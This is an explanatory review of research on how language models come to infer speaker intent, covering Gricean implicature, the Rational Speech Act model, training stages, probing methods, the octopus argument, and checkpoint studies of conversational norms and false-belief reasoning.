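# How language models come to infer speaker intent during pretraining and fine-tuning

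## What does it mean for a language model to infer a speaker's intent?

Speaker intent is what a person is trying to convey or get done by saying something, and it may differ from the literal meaning of the words. Suppose Esther asks Juan, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan answers, "I have to work." Juan has not mentioned the party, but Esther will understand his answer as a no. To do so, she has to infer several things he did not say: that he is answering her question, that he works at the same time as the party, that he cannot be in both places, and that he expects her to see all this.

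*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) used exchanges like this one to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which generate text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The paper also gives an example in which a user wrote "Have you seen my phone?" and a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, replied that it had. The reply answers the literal question but doesn't help someone looking for a phone. Linguists use the term "pragmatic competence" for the ability to use context to work out or convey meaning beyond the literal words.

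### Grice and implicature

Most work on the subject starts from *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975), in which the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people normally contribute what the conversation's shared purpose requires at each point. He called this the cooperative principle and placed four groups of more specific rules, the maxims, under it.

Under the maxim of Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs. A teacher who recommends a student for a philosophy job by praising only his English and his attendance has given too little, so the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. Under Quality, speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for. When a man says "X is a fine friend" of somebody who has just betrayed him to a business rival, his audience can tell that he does not believe it and looks for a related thought that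 he does believe, most obviously the opposite. Relation is "Be relevant". When a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner, the remark is relevant only if the passer-by thinks that the garage may be open and have petrol to sell. Under Manner, speakers should be clear, brief and orderly. A reviewer who writes that a singer produced sounds closely matching the score of "Home sweet home", when "sang" would have done, implies that the performance was dreadful.

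In these cases, the listener picks up what Grice called an implicature, a meaning that the speaker expects the listener to infer but does not say. Grice also gave a general pattern for working out implicatures, which fits Juan's reply. Juan has said that he has to work, and nothing suggests that he has stopped cooperating. His reply would be irrelevant unless he thought that work would keep him from the party. He knows that Esther can see this, and he does nothing to stop her thinking it. So he has implicated that he is not coming. Grice required that such an argument be available, but he allowed that listeners may grasp the implicature intuitively without going through it. His account therefore leaves open what steps a listener, or a language model, takes.

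The literal meaning of Juan's sentence doesn't include what he implies, so he can withdraw the implication without contradicting himself, as in "I have to work, but I'll come by at ten". A listener who had only learned that "I have to work" means "no" would misunderstand him here.

Requests are often indirect too. *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (Clark, 1979) describes how a speaker who says "Can you tell me what time it is?" asks about an ability and by doing so requests the time. A cooperative listener may respond to both meanings ("Yes, I can, it's six") or only to the request ("It's six"). "Yes, I can" alone fails because the speaker still doesn't know the time, whereas giving the time also shows that the listener is able to give it. Clark also points out that English has stock forms for such requests. "Can you pass the salt?" is close to a formula, but "This soup needs salt" becomes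 a request only when both people know certain facts, such as that they are at dinner and that the listener is near the salt shaker. A language model could learn the formula as it learns an idiom, but to recognize the remark about the soup as a request, it would also have to take such facts into account.

### The Rational Speech Act model

Grice described the reasoning in prose. In 2012, the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework, which turns it into probabilities that one can calculate. In the basic version, a listener reasons about a speaker, who reasons about a simpler listener. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains this version step by step.

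The simpler, literal listener knows only which states of the world make an utterance true. On hearing utterance u, this listener rules out every world s in which u is false and keeps the prior beliefs P(s) about the rest:

P_literal(s | u) ∝ P(s) × truth(u, s)

Here truth(u, s) is 1 or 0, and the sign ∝ means that one rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The speaker knows the true world and favors utterances that would lead the literal listener to it, less any cost C(u), such as the effort of a long sentence:

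P_speaker(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log P_literal(s | u) − C(u)])

The number α sets how strictly the speaker goes for the best utterance. With α = 1 and no costs, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, and the speaker picks each utterance in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would then give to the true world. Finally the pragmatic listener works backward, by Bayes' rule, from the utterance to the world that probably led the speaker to choose it:

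P_pragmatic(s | u) ∝ P(s) × P_speaker(u | s)

*Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013) applies this model to the standard example, the word "some". On hearing "Alex ate some of the cookies", people tend to infer that Alex left a few, although the sentence is literally true even if Alex ate them all. We can illustrate this with two possible worlds, "some but not all" and "all", each with a prior probability of 0.5, and a speaker who chooses between the words "some" and "all".

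The literal listener who hears "some" still assigns each world a probability of 0.5, because "some" is true in both. If the listener hears "all" instead, the probability goes to 1 for the only world where "all" is true.

If Alex ate some but not all, "all" would be false, so the speaker says "some" with probability 1. If Alex ate all of them, the literal listener would infer the truth with probability 0.5 from "some" and with probability 1 from "all". When these weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the speaker says "some" with probability 1/3 and "all" with probability 2/3.

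When the pragmatic listener hears "some", it multiplies the prior probability of each world by the probability that the speaker would say "some" in that world. This gives 0.5 × 1 = 1/2 for "some but not all" and 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/6 for "all". Dividing 1/2 by the total of 2/3 gives 0.75. Considering what the speaker could have said instead has raised the listener's probability of "not all" from 0.5 to 0.75.

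The strength of the inference depends on the speaker and on the listener's prior beliefs. A more exacting speaker, with α = 2, raises the probability of "not all" to about 0.83. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) considers a case in which Alex is known for finishing the plate. If the listener starts out 90 percent sure that Alex ate everything, "some" raises the probability of "not all" from 0.1 to only about 0.19, so "all" is still more likely. The basic calculation also assumes that the speaker knows how many cookies are left, but extended versions drop that assumption.

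*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects to treating RSA as a version of Grice's theory, arguing that a literal listener has no useful place in a theory where speaker and hearer both expect cooperation from the start. Degen uses the literal listener to tie the calculation to literal meaning and does not claim that such people exist. On this reading, RSA specifies what a reasonable listener should conclude and how firmly, but not how a person or a language model computes it. Either may reach the same conclusion in a different way.

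### Three abilities under one name

Researchers who report that a model understands intent may mean any of several abilities. One is interpreting a remark that one person makes to another. In the test with Esther and Juan, the model reads a transcript of a conversation it isn't part of, and the wording of the test ("which means...") makes it clear that the remark needs interpreting.

Another is tracking what a character believes, which psychologists study as theory of mind. Their standard test is the false belief task. Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben moves them to a bag. The test-taker must say where Anna will look when she returns. The right answer is the drawer, because Anna does not know that Ben moved the keys. Nobody in the story needs to speak, so the task may involve no implicature.

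Language models can also infer what a user wants from them, and this is the ability users depend on most. The user often has an implicit goal, an unstated aim or requirement behind the request. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of a person who shows a model a birdhouse they have just built. Some people who do this want the model to acknowledge the achievement and others want it to find the flaws, but their closing messages can be word for word the same.

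These abilities draw on different things. To interpret Juan's reply, a model needs common knowledge about jobs and parties, but it does not need to track who knows what. Understanding Anna's mistake requires that tracking but no knowledge of conversational norms. In the birdhouse example, nobody asks the model what the person meant, so it has to infer the intention unprompted and use it to shape its reply. A model that could identify the intention correctly in a quiz may still respond with a list of improvements.

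Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) show that last gap in a simple game. In *Position*, they distinguish literal theory of mind, predicting what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, adapting one's own behavior to that agent. They had open models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. The models predicted that move correctly more than nine times in ten, but they chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often, even though always playing the winning reply would have beaten the opponent almost every round. Riemer and colleagues measure this failure as regret, the points a player gives up compared with the best possible play. They argue that neither skill guarantees the other. The models tested, such as Llama 2, date from 2023, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes a mismatch between what models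 predict about others and what they do themselves.

### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, so asking when it learns to infer intent means asking in which stage. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, up to 6 trillion tokens for OLMo 2, an openly documented family of models. Late in pretraining, many developers switch to a smaller, selected body of data, often including questions with answers, in a phase called mid-training. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been tuned to act as an assistant. But a base model may already have seen many requests with good answers, so its skill does not always come from raw text alone.

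The next stage is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from examples of requests and good responses. Ruis and colleagues distinguish between models whose trainers wrote one instruction for an entire dataset and models whose trainers wrote a new one for each example, which makes the data more varied.

The next stage, preference optimization, uses judgments of which response is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a second model to predict those judgments, then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of better and worse responses, without a second model. Many developers add further reinforcement learning, for example on math problems whose answers a program can check. Post-training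 means all training after pretraining and mid-training.

To find out what a training stage contributes, researchers compare the model before and after it. That requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and companies seldom release them. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier conclusions because the models studied included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and outsiders do not know which methods OpenAI applied to them or when. They instead used OLMo 2 and other open model families that come in base, SFT and DPO versions.

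### Ways of measuring the ability

The least demanding test compares the probabilities of two continuations. Ruis and colleagues write out the exchange between Esther and Juan followed by "which means no", then write it again with "yes" in place of "no". The model is correct if it assigns the first text the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. The test suits base models and early checkpoints because the model doesn't have to follow instructions or compose an answer. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the test is lenient, since a model passes if it ranks "no" above "yes" even when it would have written something else.

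When two continuations differ by more than a word, a model can favor one for its wording rather than its meaning. Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues (2025), in *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?*, tested models trained on only about as much text as a child hears. In one item, the question is "How do you prefer your tea?" and the possible answers are "With milk" and "In a cup". They divide each answer's total log-probability by its number of tokens to adjust for length, but they suspect that "In a cup" may still score well merely because it is a common phrase. Picking the right meaning also doesn't show that a model could produce it. Askari and colleagues cite a study of Chinese dialogues in which most models recognized implicatures in a multiple-choice test but could not put them into words correctly.

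Free-form answers address that weakness. Yu and colleagues give a model a question, such as "Are you going to the gym?", and two replies that both mean yes. One is a frank reply about having slacked off lately, and the other is a sarcastic "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model must explain what each speaker intends and why someone would choose that reply over the other. GPT-4.1 grades the explanation out of ten against a reference that GPT-4o wrote and three annotators approved. It also picks the better of two models' explanations. People rated a subset as well, and GPT-4.1's scores correlated with theirs at 0.65 to 0.85.

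Asking a model to explain a speaker's intention tests far more than a yes-or-no question does, but the grade also depends on how well the model writes. Fine-tuning teaches a model to write orderly explanations, so a higher score afterward could reflect better inference, better writing or both. Yu and colleagues give every version of a model the same prompt template, designed to get coherent answers from base models, which reduces the problem but cannot remove it entirely. Explaining an intention on request also doesn't show that a model would act on one without being asked.

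To train a linear probe, a researcher records the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and trains a simple classifier to read some property from them instead of from the model's output. For the birdhouse messages, Kwon takes the activations at the point just before the model would begin its reply and trains the probe to distinguish people who want recognition from people who want evaluation. A probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons, so much depends on the controls. Kwon tests the probe on phrasings absent from its training data, checks that a classifier given only which words occur does no better than chance on those phrasings, and shuffles the labels to measure how well a probe can score by luck.

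A probe may detect something that merely accompanies the property of interest. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that seems to detect whether a word is a noun or a verb but may just be recognizing the word. Probes can also be brittle. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of when a model should step into a group conversation, a probe trained on three-line reconstructions fell to near chance on complete conversations. Most importantly, a successful probe shows that information about intent is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by changing the activations along the direction that the probe found and checking whether the reply changes.

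## Why would predicting the next word teach a model to infer intent?

During pretraining, a language model sees only text, with no labels for what the writer meant. The usual explanation of how it could still learn about intent is that people's reasons for writing affect what they write, so inferring those reasons helps predict the text. For example, a guest who wants to warn others about a hotel writes different sentences from a guest who wants to recommend it. A model that can tell from the first paragraph of a review which of the two wrote it will predict the second paragraph better.

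### The sum over possible intents

One can write the argument as an equation, with a sum over every intent that the writer or speaker might have:

P(next words | context) = Σ P(intent | context) × P(next words | intent, context)

The probability of the next words is a sum over the speaker's possible intents, where each term is the product of two factors. The first is the probability of the intent given the text so far, which the pragmatic listener in the RSA model also computes. The second is the probability of the next words if the speaker has that intent. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives the same sum for hidden variables in general, such as the style of a text or the details of a task.

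Here is an invented example. In a story, a visitor says "It's cold in here" to his host. The context makes it 70 percent likely that he wants her to do something about it and 30 percent likely that he is only remarking on it. Suppose that "She closed the window" comes next with probability 0.6 after a request and 0.05 after a mere remark. The right prediction is then

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.435

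A model that ignores the context and treats the two intents as equally likely arrives at a lower figure:

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325

Pretraining scores a model by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the host closes the window, the better model's loss is lower by ln(0.435/0.325), or about 0.29 nats. But if she does something else, the better model does worse, because it gave that outcome a probability of 0.565 and the other model gave it 0.675. This costs it about 0.18 nats. Weighting the two cases by how often they happen gives the average gain:

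0.435 × 0.2915 − 0.565 × 0.1779 ≈ 0.026 nats

This average covers only whether she closes the window. Over a longer passage, knowing the visitor's intent could improve the model's predictions more, or not at all, since inferring an intent helps only where the intent changes what comes next.

Some other things a model can learn reduce its loss far more than inferring intent does. A model that gives equal probability to 50,000 possible tokens has a loss of about 10.8 nats on every token, and it can remove several of those nats by learning how common each token is. Training changes a model in the direction that reduces its loss fastest, so large gains across all text should come before small gains in a few passages. A model also can't use the visitor's intent until it can parse the sentence and has learned that an open window lets in cold air. Both points suggest that models learn to infer intent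 late in pretraining.

That is a hypothesis, and an invented example cannot confirm it. Models may make some small gains early because the pattern is easy to learn, as with stock requests that begin "Can you". Establishing the timing requires examining checkpoints from training, which the next section covers.

The equation also does not determine what happens inside a model. It holds for any hidden variable we define, whether or not the model represents it. A model could arrive at 0.435 by learning which kinds of scene tend to end with a closed window, even if nothing in its activations represents a request.

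### Inferring the author

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, and that these representations influence what the models write.

Andreas began with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe the propositions on list A, some believe those on list B, and the rest believe everything on both lists, even where the propositions contradict each other. Each article has one author and consists of ten propositions that author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles without author labels and trained a small LSTM (an older kind of neural network than the transformers behind current chatbots) to predict them.

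The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but an article's opening is strong evidence about its author. Suppose the lists are equally long and don't overlap, and an author who draws on both picks from list A half the time. An A-type author is then 32 times as likely as that author to open with five propositions from list A. After such an opening, a good model should predict more propositions from list A.

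A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the author's type in 98 percent of new articles. If each token is one proposition, that is about the highest accuracy possible, since authors who draw on both lists will occasionally take their first five propositions from the same list. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89 percent of the time. So the network inferred the author's type and used it, although its only task was prediction.

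Applying this to real text requires further assumptions. In Andreas's model, a person's beliefs and desires produce an intention, which produces an utterance. A training corpus collects many people's utterances but not the beliefs, desires and intentions behind them. He also assumes that individual documents are mostly coherent, even though the web as a whole isn't. He acknowledges that some text comes from automated processes or has no communicative intention behind it.

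Of the findings from real models that Andreas reviews, the closest to intent is from a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings, and found that one unit's activation predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92 percent accuracy. Fixing that unit at an extreme value made the network write favorable or unfavorable reviews. This is good evidence that a model can learn and use an author's aim without labels. But praising or criticizing a product is about the simplest aim a writer can have, and reviewers usually make it obvious.

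In another experiment, a model answered questions that people on the internet tend to get wrong. Its share of truthful answers rose from about 38 to 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20 percent when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. Andreas takes this to mean that the model infers what the supposed author wants to achieve. However, the experiment measured only the answers, and the prompts differed in style as well as purpose. Andreas also says the evidence covers only narrow aspects of belief and intention, all in English.

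### Inferring the task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applies the same sum to a hidden variable that governs a whole document. The paper tries to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". Xie and colleagues suggest that the model learned this ability from documents such as biographies. To continue a biography well, it has to infer what kind of document it is reading, and it can then recognize the same pattern in a prompt.

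A prompt of this kind is difficult because, unlike a biography, it jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the model will still reach the best possible prediction as the number of examples grows, as long as each example provides more evidence for the right hidden variable (which they call a concept) than the jumps between examples provide against it. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence.

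The proof assumes that the language model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly, that the right concept occurred in that text, and that a hidden Markov model generated every document. A hidden Markov model is a simple process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each.

Xie and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way by training some on about ten million tokens of artificial text built from five concepts. The networks learned tasks from their prompts and did better with more examples. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept, which left nothing to infer, and when the text consisted of random transitions between tokens. It also failed for concepts missing from the training text. If intents work the same way, a model should infer the kinds of intent in its training text and have trouble with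 new ones.

The experiment also shows that the loss may be a poor measure of this kind of inference. In one comparison, a 16-layer transformer had a loss of 1.33 on unseen text, and an LSTM had a loss of 1.35. Yet the LSTM got 96 percent of the in-context predictions right, while the transformer got only 85 percent. This is to be expected from the window example, where inferring the hidden variable also made little difference to the average.

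### What cooperative speakers leave in their text

Xie and colleagues' artificial documents have no speakers trying to inform anyone. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) asked what a model could learn if all its text came from speakers who follow Grice's principles. They focused on entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is, so "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

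These speakers are close to the speaker in the RSA model, except that their listener remembers earlier sentences. Someone who has just said "I have two cats" gains nothing by adding "I have a cat", so such speakers will rarely do it. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen proved that sentence x entails sentence y exactly when

P(x, y) / P(x, end) = P(y, y) / P(y, end)

where "end" means that the speaker stops. The left side compares saying y after x with stopping after x. The right side makes the same comparison after y itself, when saying y again certainly adds nothing. If the two sides are equal, y is just as redundant after x as it is after y, so x must already have conveyed it. A perfect model of such text would therefore contain enough information to decide whether any sentence entails any other.

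But the test requires accurate probabilities for things that people almost never say, such as the same sentence twice in a row. Estimating them by counting would require around 10^10 training sentences for four-word sentences, about as many as GPT-3 had, and around 10^17 for ten-word sentences. Language models can generalize beyond what they have counted, but errors on such rare strings hardly affect the average loss, so training does little to correct them.

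A follow-up paper, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024), tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. On several large collections of sentence pairs, the models' probabilities distinguished entailment from its absence well above chance, and better models did so more accurately. Public checkpoints of Pythia-12B show that the signal rose sharply early in training, after about a billion tokens. Surprisingly, the models tended to score entailed sentences as more likely continuations, the opposite of the theory's prediction that speakers avoid them.

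Merrill, Wu and colleagues then checked real text and found that between about 0.2 and 1.9 percent of sentences in books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and online answers followed logically from the five sentences before them. They estimate that strictly Gricean speakers would write such a sentence less than once in 10,000. Real writers repeat themselves for emphasis and end arguments with conclusions that the reader could have drawn. One reviewer complained that a beer came with a lemon in it, then added that it was not an orange but a lemon. The addition gives no new information about the fruit, but it expresses the reviewer's annoyance.

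The reversal might come from explanations that lead up to an entailed conclusion, or from errors in the models' probabilities. Either way, the result supports the general idea that text contains traces of meaning, but the specific theory of why it does needs work. The test also recovers only which sentences follow from which, not a speaker's reason for saying something, such as why someone brings up their cats.

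### The octopus objection

This line of work is partly a response to Bender and Koller (2020). *Climbing towards NLU* argues that a model trained only on the form of language (the observable words) cannot learn meaning, which it defines as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to evoke. On this definition, understanding a sentence means recovering the intent behind it, so the objection applies directly to intent inference.

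They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it becomes good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in reply to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never been able to connect the words in the messages to actual sticks or bears.

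Bender and Koller argue that more text would not solve the problem, because people constantly form new intents about a changing world and the octopus cannot memorize a reply to each. They likewise argue that a model that has seen only Java programs, never their inputs and outputs, cannot learn what the programs do when run.

Critics replied that text contains more than form. Programmers write unit tests, which specify what code should produce, and a line such as "assert x == 3" is likely to be true. People who write ordinary prose also tend to say what they believe. Bender and Koller accept that unit tests could provide weak grounding, but hold that somebody would have to equip the learner to recognize and interpret them.

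*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines what a learner can work out about meaning by asking whether any two expressions it chooses have the same value in a given context. If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can find a way to represent that value. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to the expression, then uses that string's position to stand for the value. If values can change with context, as they do for variables in a program, there are languages for which no finite number of questions is enough.

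*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) found a similar pattern in practice. Models trained only on expressions from a logical language could evaluate them consistently when meanings were fixed, but did substantially worse when meanings depended on context. Because speaker intent depends on context, these results give some support to both sides: text can teach meaning, but it teaches the context-dependent part least well. However, the proof concerns exact success on every expression in an artificial class of languages, so it doesn't rule out a model that guesses intent correctly most of the time.

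Another reply is that the octopus may know more about coconuts than Bender and Koller allow. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes some philosophers' view that the relations among a model's internal representations may match the relations among things in the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues for this from experiments in which researchers could map representations learned from text onto representations learned from images. If the mapping works, it would help the octopus understand what A is talking about, but the octopus would still have to work out what A wants.

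The two sides also disagree about what would count as evidence. Bender and Koller ask for tasks that connect language to something outside it, such as running a program or pointing to the part of a photograph that someone called cute. They distrust success on text-only tests because models often exploit accidental patterns. BERT, a Google model from 2018, did well on a test of argument comprehension but fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the items. Bender and Koller also consider that a model might learn accurate translation from separate texts in two languages. They write that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that one could also conclude that translation doesn't require understanding.

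*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that Bender and Koller's central claim doesn't by itself predict how well models will do on tasks that involve only language. Their bear story does predict that models will eventually fail, since the octopus gives itself away. When they tried A's plea for help on GPT-2, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but developers have also trained them on images and human judgments, so their success doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone.

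For Andreas, the relevant evidence is a representation of intent that can be found in a model and that changes the output when edited. In Luohan Academy's *Chris Potts*, the linguist Christopher Potts sees a lot of evidence that models are learning to map words to concepts, and he expects this to make their behavior increasingly systematic. It is enough for the prediction argument that a model can use the words it reads to estimate what a person wants. Both an internal representation and a mapping to concepts bear on that ability, though neither would satisfy someone who defines understanding as contact with the world.

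### What text leaves out

Even an ideal reader of text will miss some of what a listener in the room would notice. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, divide the uncertainty about a speaker's meaning M, given only the utterance U, into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H stands for uncertainty and C for the context that speaker and listener share. The first part is the uncertainty that remains even for a listener who knows the context, and the second is the uncertainty that the context would remove. Together they limit how often anyone can recover the meaning from the utterance alone, and no amount of training data raises that limit.

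Cheng and Cotterell tested this on Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it clear, so "have chewing gum?" may mean "do you have chewing gum?" A simple rule, which uses the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I", was right 85 percent of the time. Models with up to 14 billion parameters did little better, although the theoretical ceiling was about 93 percent. Viewers have little trouble because they can see who is talking to whom.

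The test gave the models each line in isolation, without the earlier conversation that Cheng and Cotterell count as part of the context. Pretraining text often includes some of this context. A novel may mention the open window and the visitor's shivering before he speaks, which is how a model could arrive at 70 percent. The limit is therefore tightest for transcripts and short messages, whose writers had no reason to describe what both people could see.

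Transcripts also lose tone of voice. "Great job" can be praise or sarcasm, and the transcript may contain nothing that distinguishes them. A model can still learn from the reply if it shows that the other person was hurt or laughed the remark off, but many exchanges end without a reply.

A model learning from text also doesn't experience the consequences of being misunderstood. A child who asks for the wrong thing gets it and can try again. Bender and Koller cite studies in which toddlers learned a new word from someone who was attending to the same object with them, but not from someone who spoke from behind a screen. During pretraining, a model can learn what misunderstandings and corrections look like by reading other people's ("No, I meant the other one"). But when the model itself guesses an intent wrongly, it only assigns a lower probability to the actual next words, and nobody tells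 it what they meant. Developers add similar feedback later, when they train the model on people's judgments of its replies.

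## When during pretraining, and at what size, does the ability appear?

If inferring intent improves a model's predictions only slightly, models should learn it after grammar and common facts. Researchers can test this by comparing models trained on different amounts of text, or by following a single model through its checkpoints. The evidence on conversational norms comes from comparing separate models, and the most detailed checkpoint studies test belief tracking.

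### Models trained on as little text as a child hears

Askari and colleagues based their test on one that the psychologist Luca Surian and colleagues gave to children in 1996. The children listened to recorded conversations in which one puppet asked a question and two others answered, one of them breaking a conversational rule. For instance, when asked where they lived, one puppet said London and the other said the moon. The children had to pick the puppet that gave the silly answer. The test had 25 conversations, five for each of five rules: give enough information, leave out what is redundant, tell the truth, be relevant and be polite. The first two rules are both part of Grice's maxim of Quantity. Grice also mentioned politeness but didn't include it in his four groups of maxims.

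Askari and colleagues used GPT-4 to write more conversations of this kind and corrected them by hand, which gave them 2,250 in simple vocabulary. A model is scored as correct when it assigns the higher probability to the answer that follows the rule. They tested four small model designs, each with one version trained on under 10 million words and another on under 100 million, mostly the sort of language children hear. They also tested OLMo-1B, which has a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The small models' scores are averaged over the four designs, and guessing would score 0.50.

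| Rule | Under 10M words | Under 100M words | OLMo-1B, 3T tokens | Eight children, aged about 6 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give enough information | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Leave out what is redundant | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Tell the truth | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Be relevant | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Be polite | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Overall | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

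Models trained on under 10 million words did no better than guessing on the two Quantity rules, while those trained on ten times as much text scored nearly 0.60. Truthfulness was the easiest rule for the small models, and Askari and colleagues suggest that word associations are enough to detect violations of it. "I live on the moon" is an unlikely sentence whatever the question was. But if someone asks who your best friend is and you reply "My best friend is Peter. He wears clothes", the second sentence is true and ordinary, so a model has to relate it to what the other person wanted to know to find fault with it.

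OLMo-1B learned from more than 20,000 times as much text as the better-trained small models. It gained most on the Quantity rules and barely gained on politeness, where four of the eight small models beat it. Askari and colleagues conclude that more pretraining does not automatically teach social norms. The small gain on politeness may also be partly due to the measure. "I hate it", the rude answer to "Do you like my dress?", could score well just because it is a common phrase, like "In a cup" in the earlier example about tea.

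The children's scores need caution because only eight children took part, each hearing five conversations per rule, so each score is based on 40 answers. The 0.58 for giving enough information is 23 right answers out of 40, which could easily come from guessing, so OLMo-1B's higher score on that rule is weak evidence that it does better than children. The children's perfect scores for truth and relevance are too high to be luck. The models were also tested on 2,250 conversations, while the children heard only 25.

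OLMo-1B is larger than the small models and was trained on a different mix of text, so its advantage may not come from the amount of text alone. The comparison between 10 and 100 million words better isolates the effect of the amount of text because it uses the same four model designs. It shows that models develop some sensitivity to conversational norms from very little text, but require more text to judge how much information a listener needs.

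These models only had to prefer a cooperative answer. To work out an implicature, a model must go from noticing that an answer is odd to inferring what the speaker meant by it. Scores on implicature tests and on explaining a speaker's intention also tend to rise with model size, as the next section describes.

### The false belief test

Tracking what a character believes is different from working out what a speaker means, but related to it. When someone falsely says "The wine is in the garage", a listener has to consider what the speaker believes to decide whether it is a lie or an honest mistake. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) reports suggestive evidence that language models use some of the same internal mechanisms for both tasks. If they do, when a model learns to track beliefs is a rough guide to when it learns to infer intent.

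The main checkpoint studies use the same 192 passages, published by Sean Trott and colleagues in 2023. In one story, David and Marta buy wine for a party. David leaves it in the garage and goes out. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home and wants to put the wine out. The passage breaks off after "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the researchers measure the model's probabilities for the next word. As in the story of Anna's keys, the right answer is the original location, "garage". In the true belief version, David watches Marta move the wine before he leaves, so the right answer is "fridge".

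The score depends on which of the two locations is more probable:

log-odds = log₂ [P(original location) / P(new location)]

A positive value means the model favors the garage, which is correct if David's belief is false and wrong if it is true.

There are 12 stories with 16 versions each. The versions combine a true or false belief with "thinks" or an action verb such as "goes to get". Each passage mentions both locations twice, and the versions vary which comes first and which comes last, so a model that just repeats the last location it read will score 50 percent. So will a model that always names the object's real location, since it gets every true belief passage right and every false belief passage wrong. Models that score slightly above 50 percent overall could be answering in very different ways, so the scores for each condition matter.

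In the original experiment, 613 people completed one passage each, and about 82.7 percent of their answers were correct. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the passages to 41 open models. The models averaged 56.4 percent correct, and the best reached 74.5 percent. In 14 models, the output probabilities depended reliably on whether the character had seen the object move. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

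Trott and colleagues left out the strongest commercial models because their developers disclose too little about their training. Other researchers have found that large proprietary models match adults on similar tests. The scores here come from small and medium-sized open models, whose training outsiders can examine, and are not an upper limit for language models in general.

### Grammar first, beliefs much later

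In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) ran the test on 50 checkpoints from each of four sizes of OLMo 2. They searched the model's published training data for the passages and found none, so OLMo 2 could not have memorized the answers. To compare belief tracking with grammar, they also used BLiMP, which tests 67 grammatical phenomena with pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is acceptable.

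The 7-billion-parameter model passed 80 percent on BLiMP within 25 billion tokens of training and stayed above that level. It took at least 300 billion tokens to score consistently above chance on the false belief test, and its scores kept fluctuating afterward.

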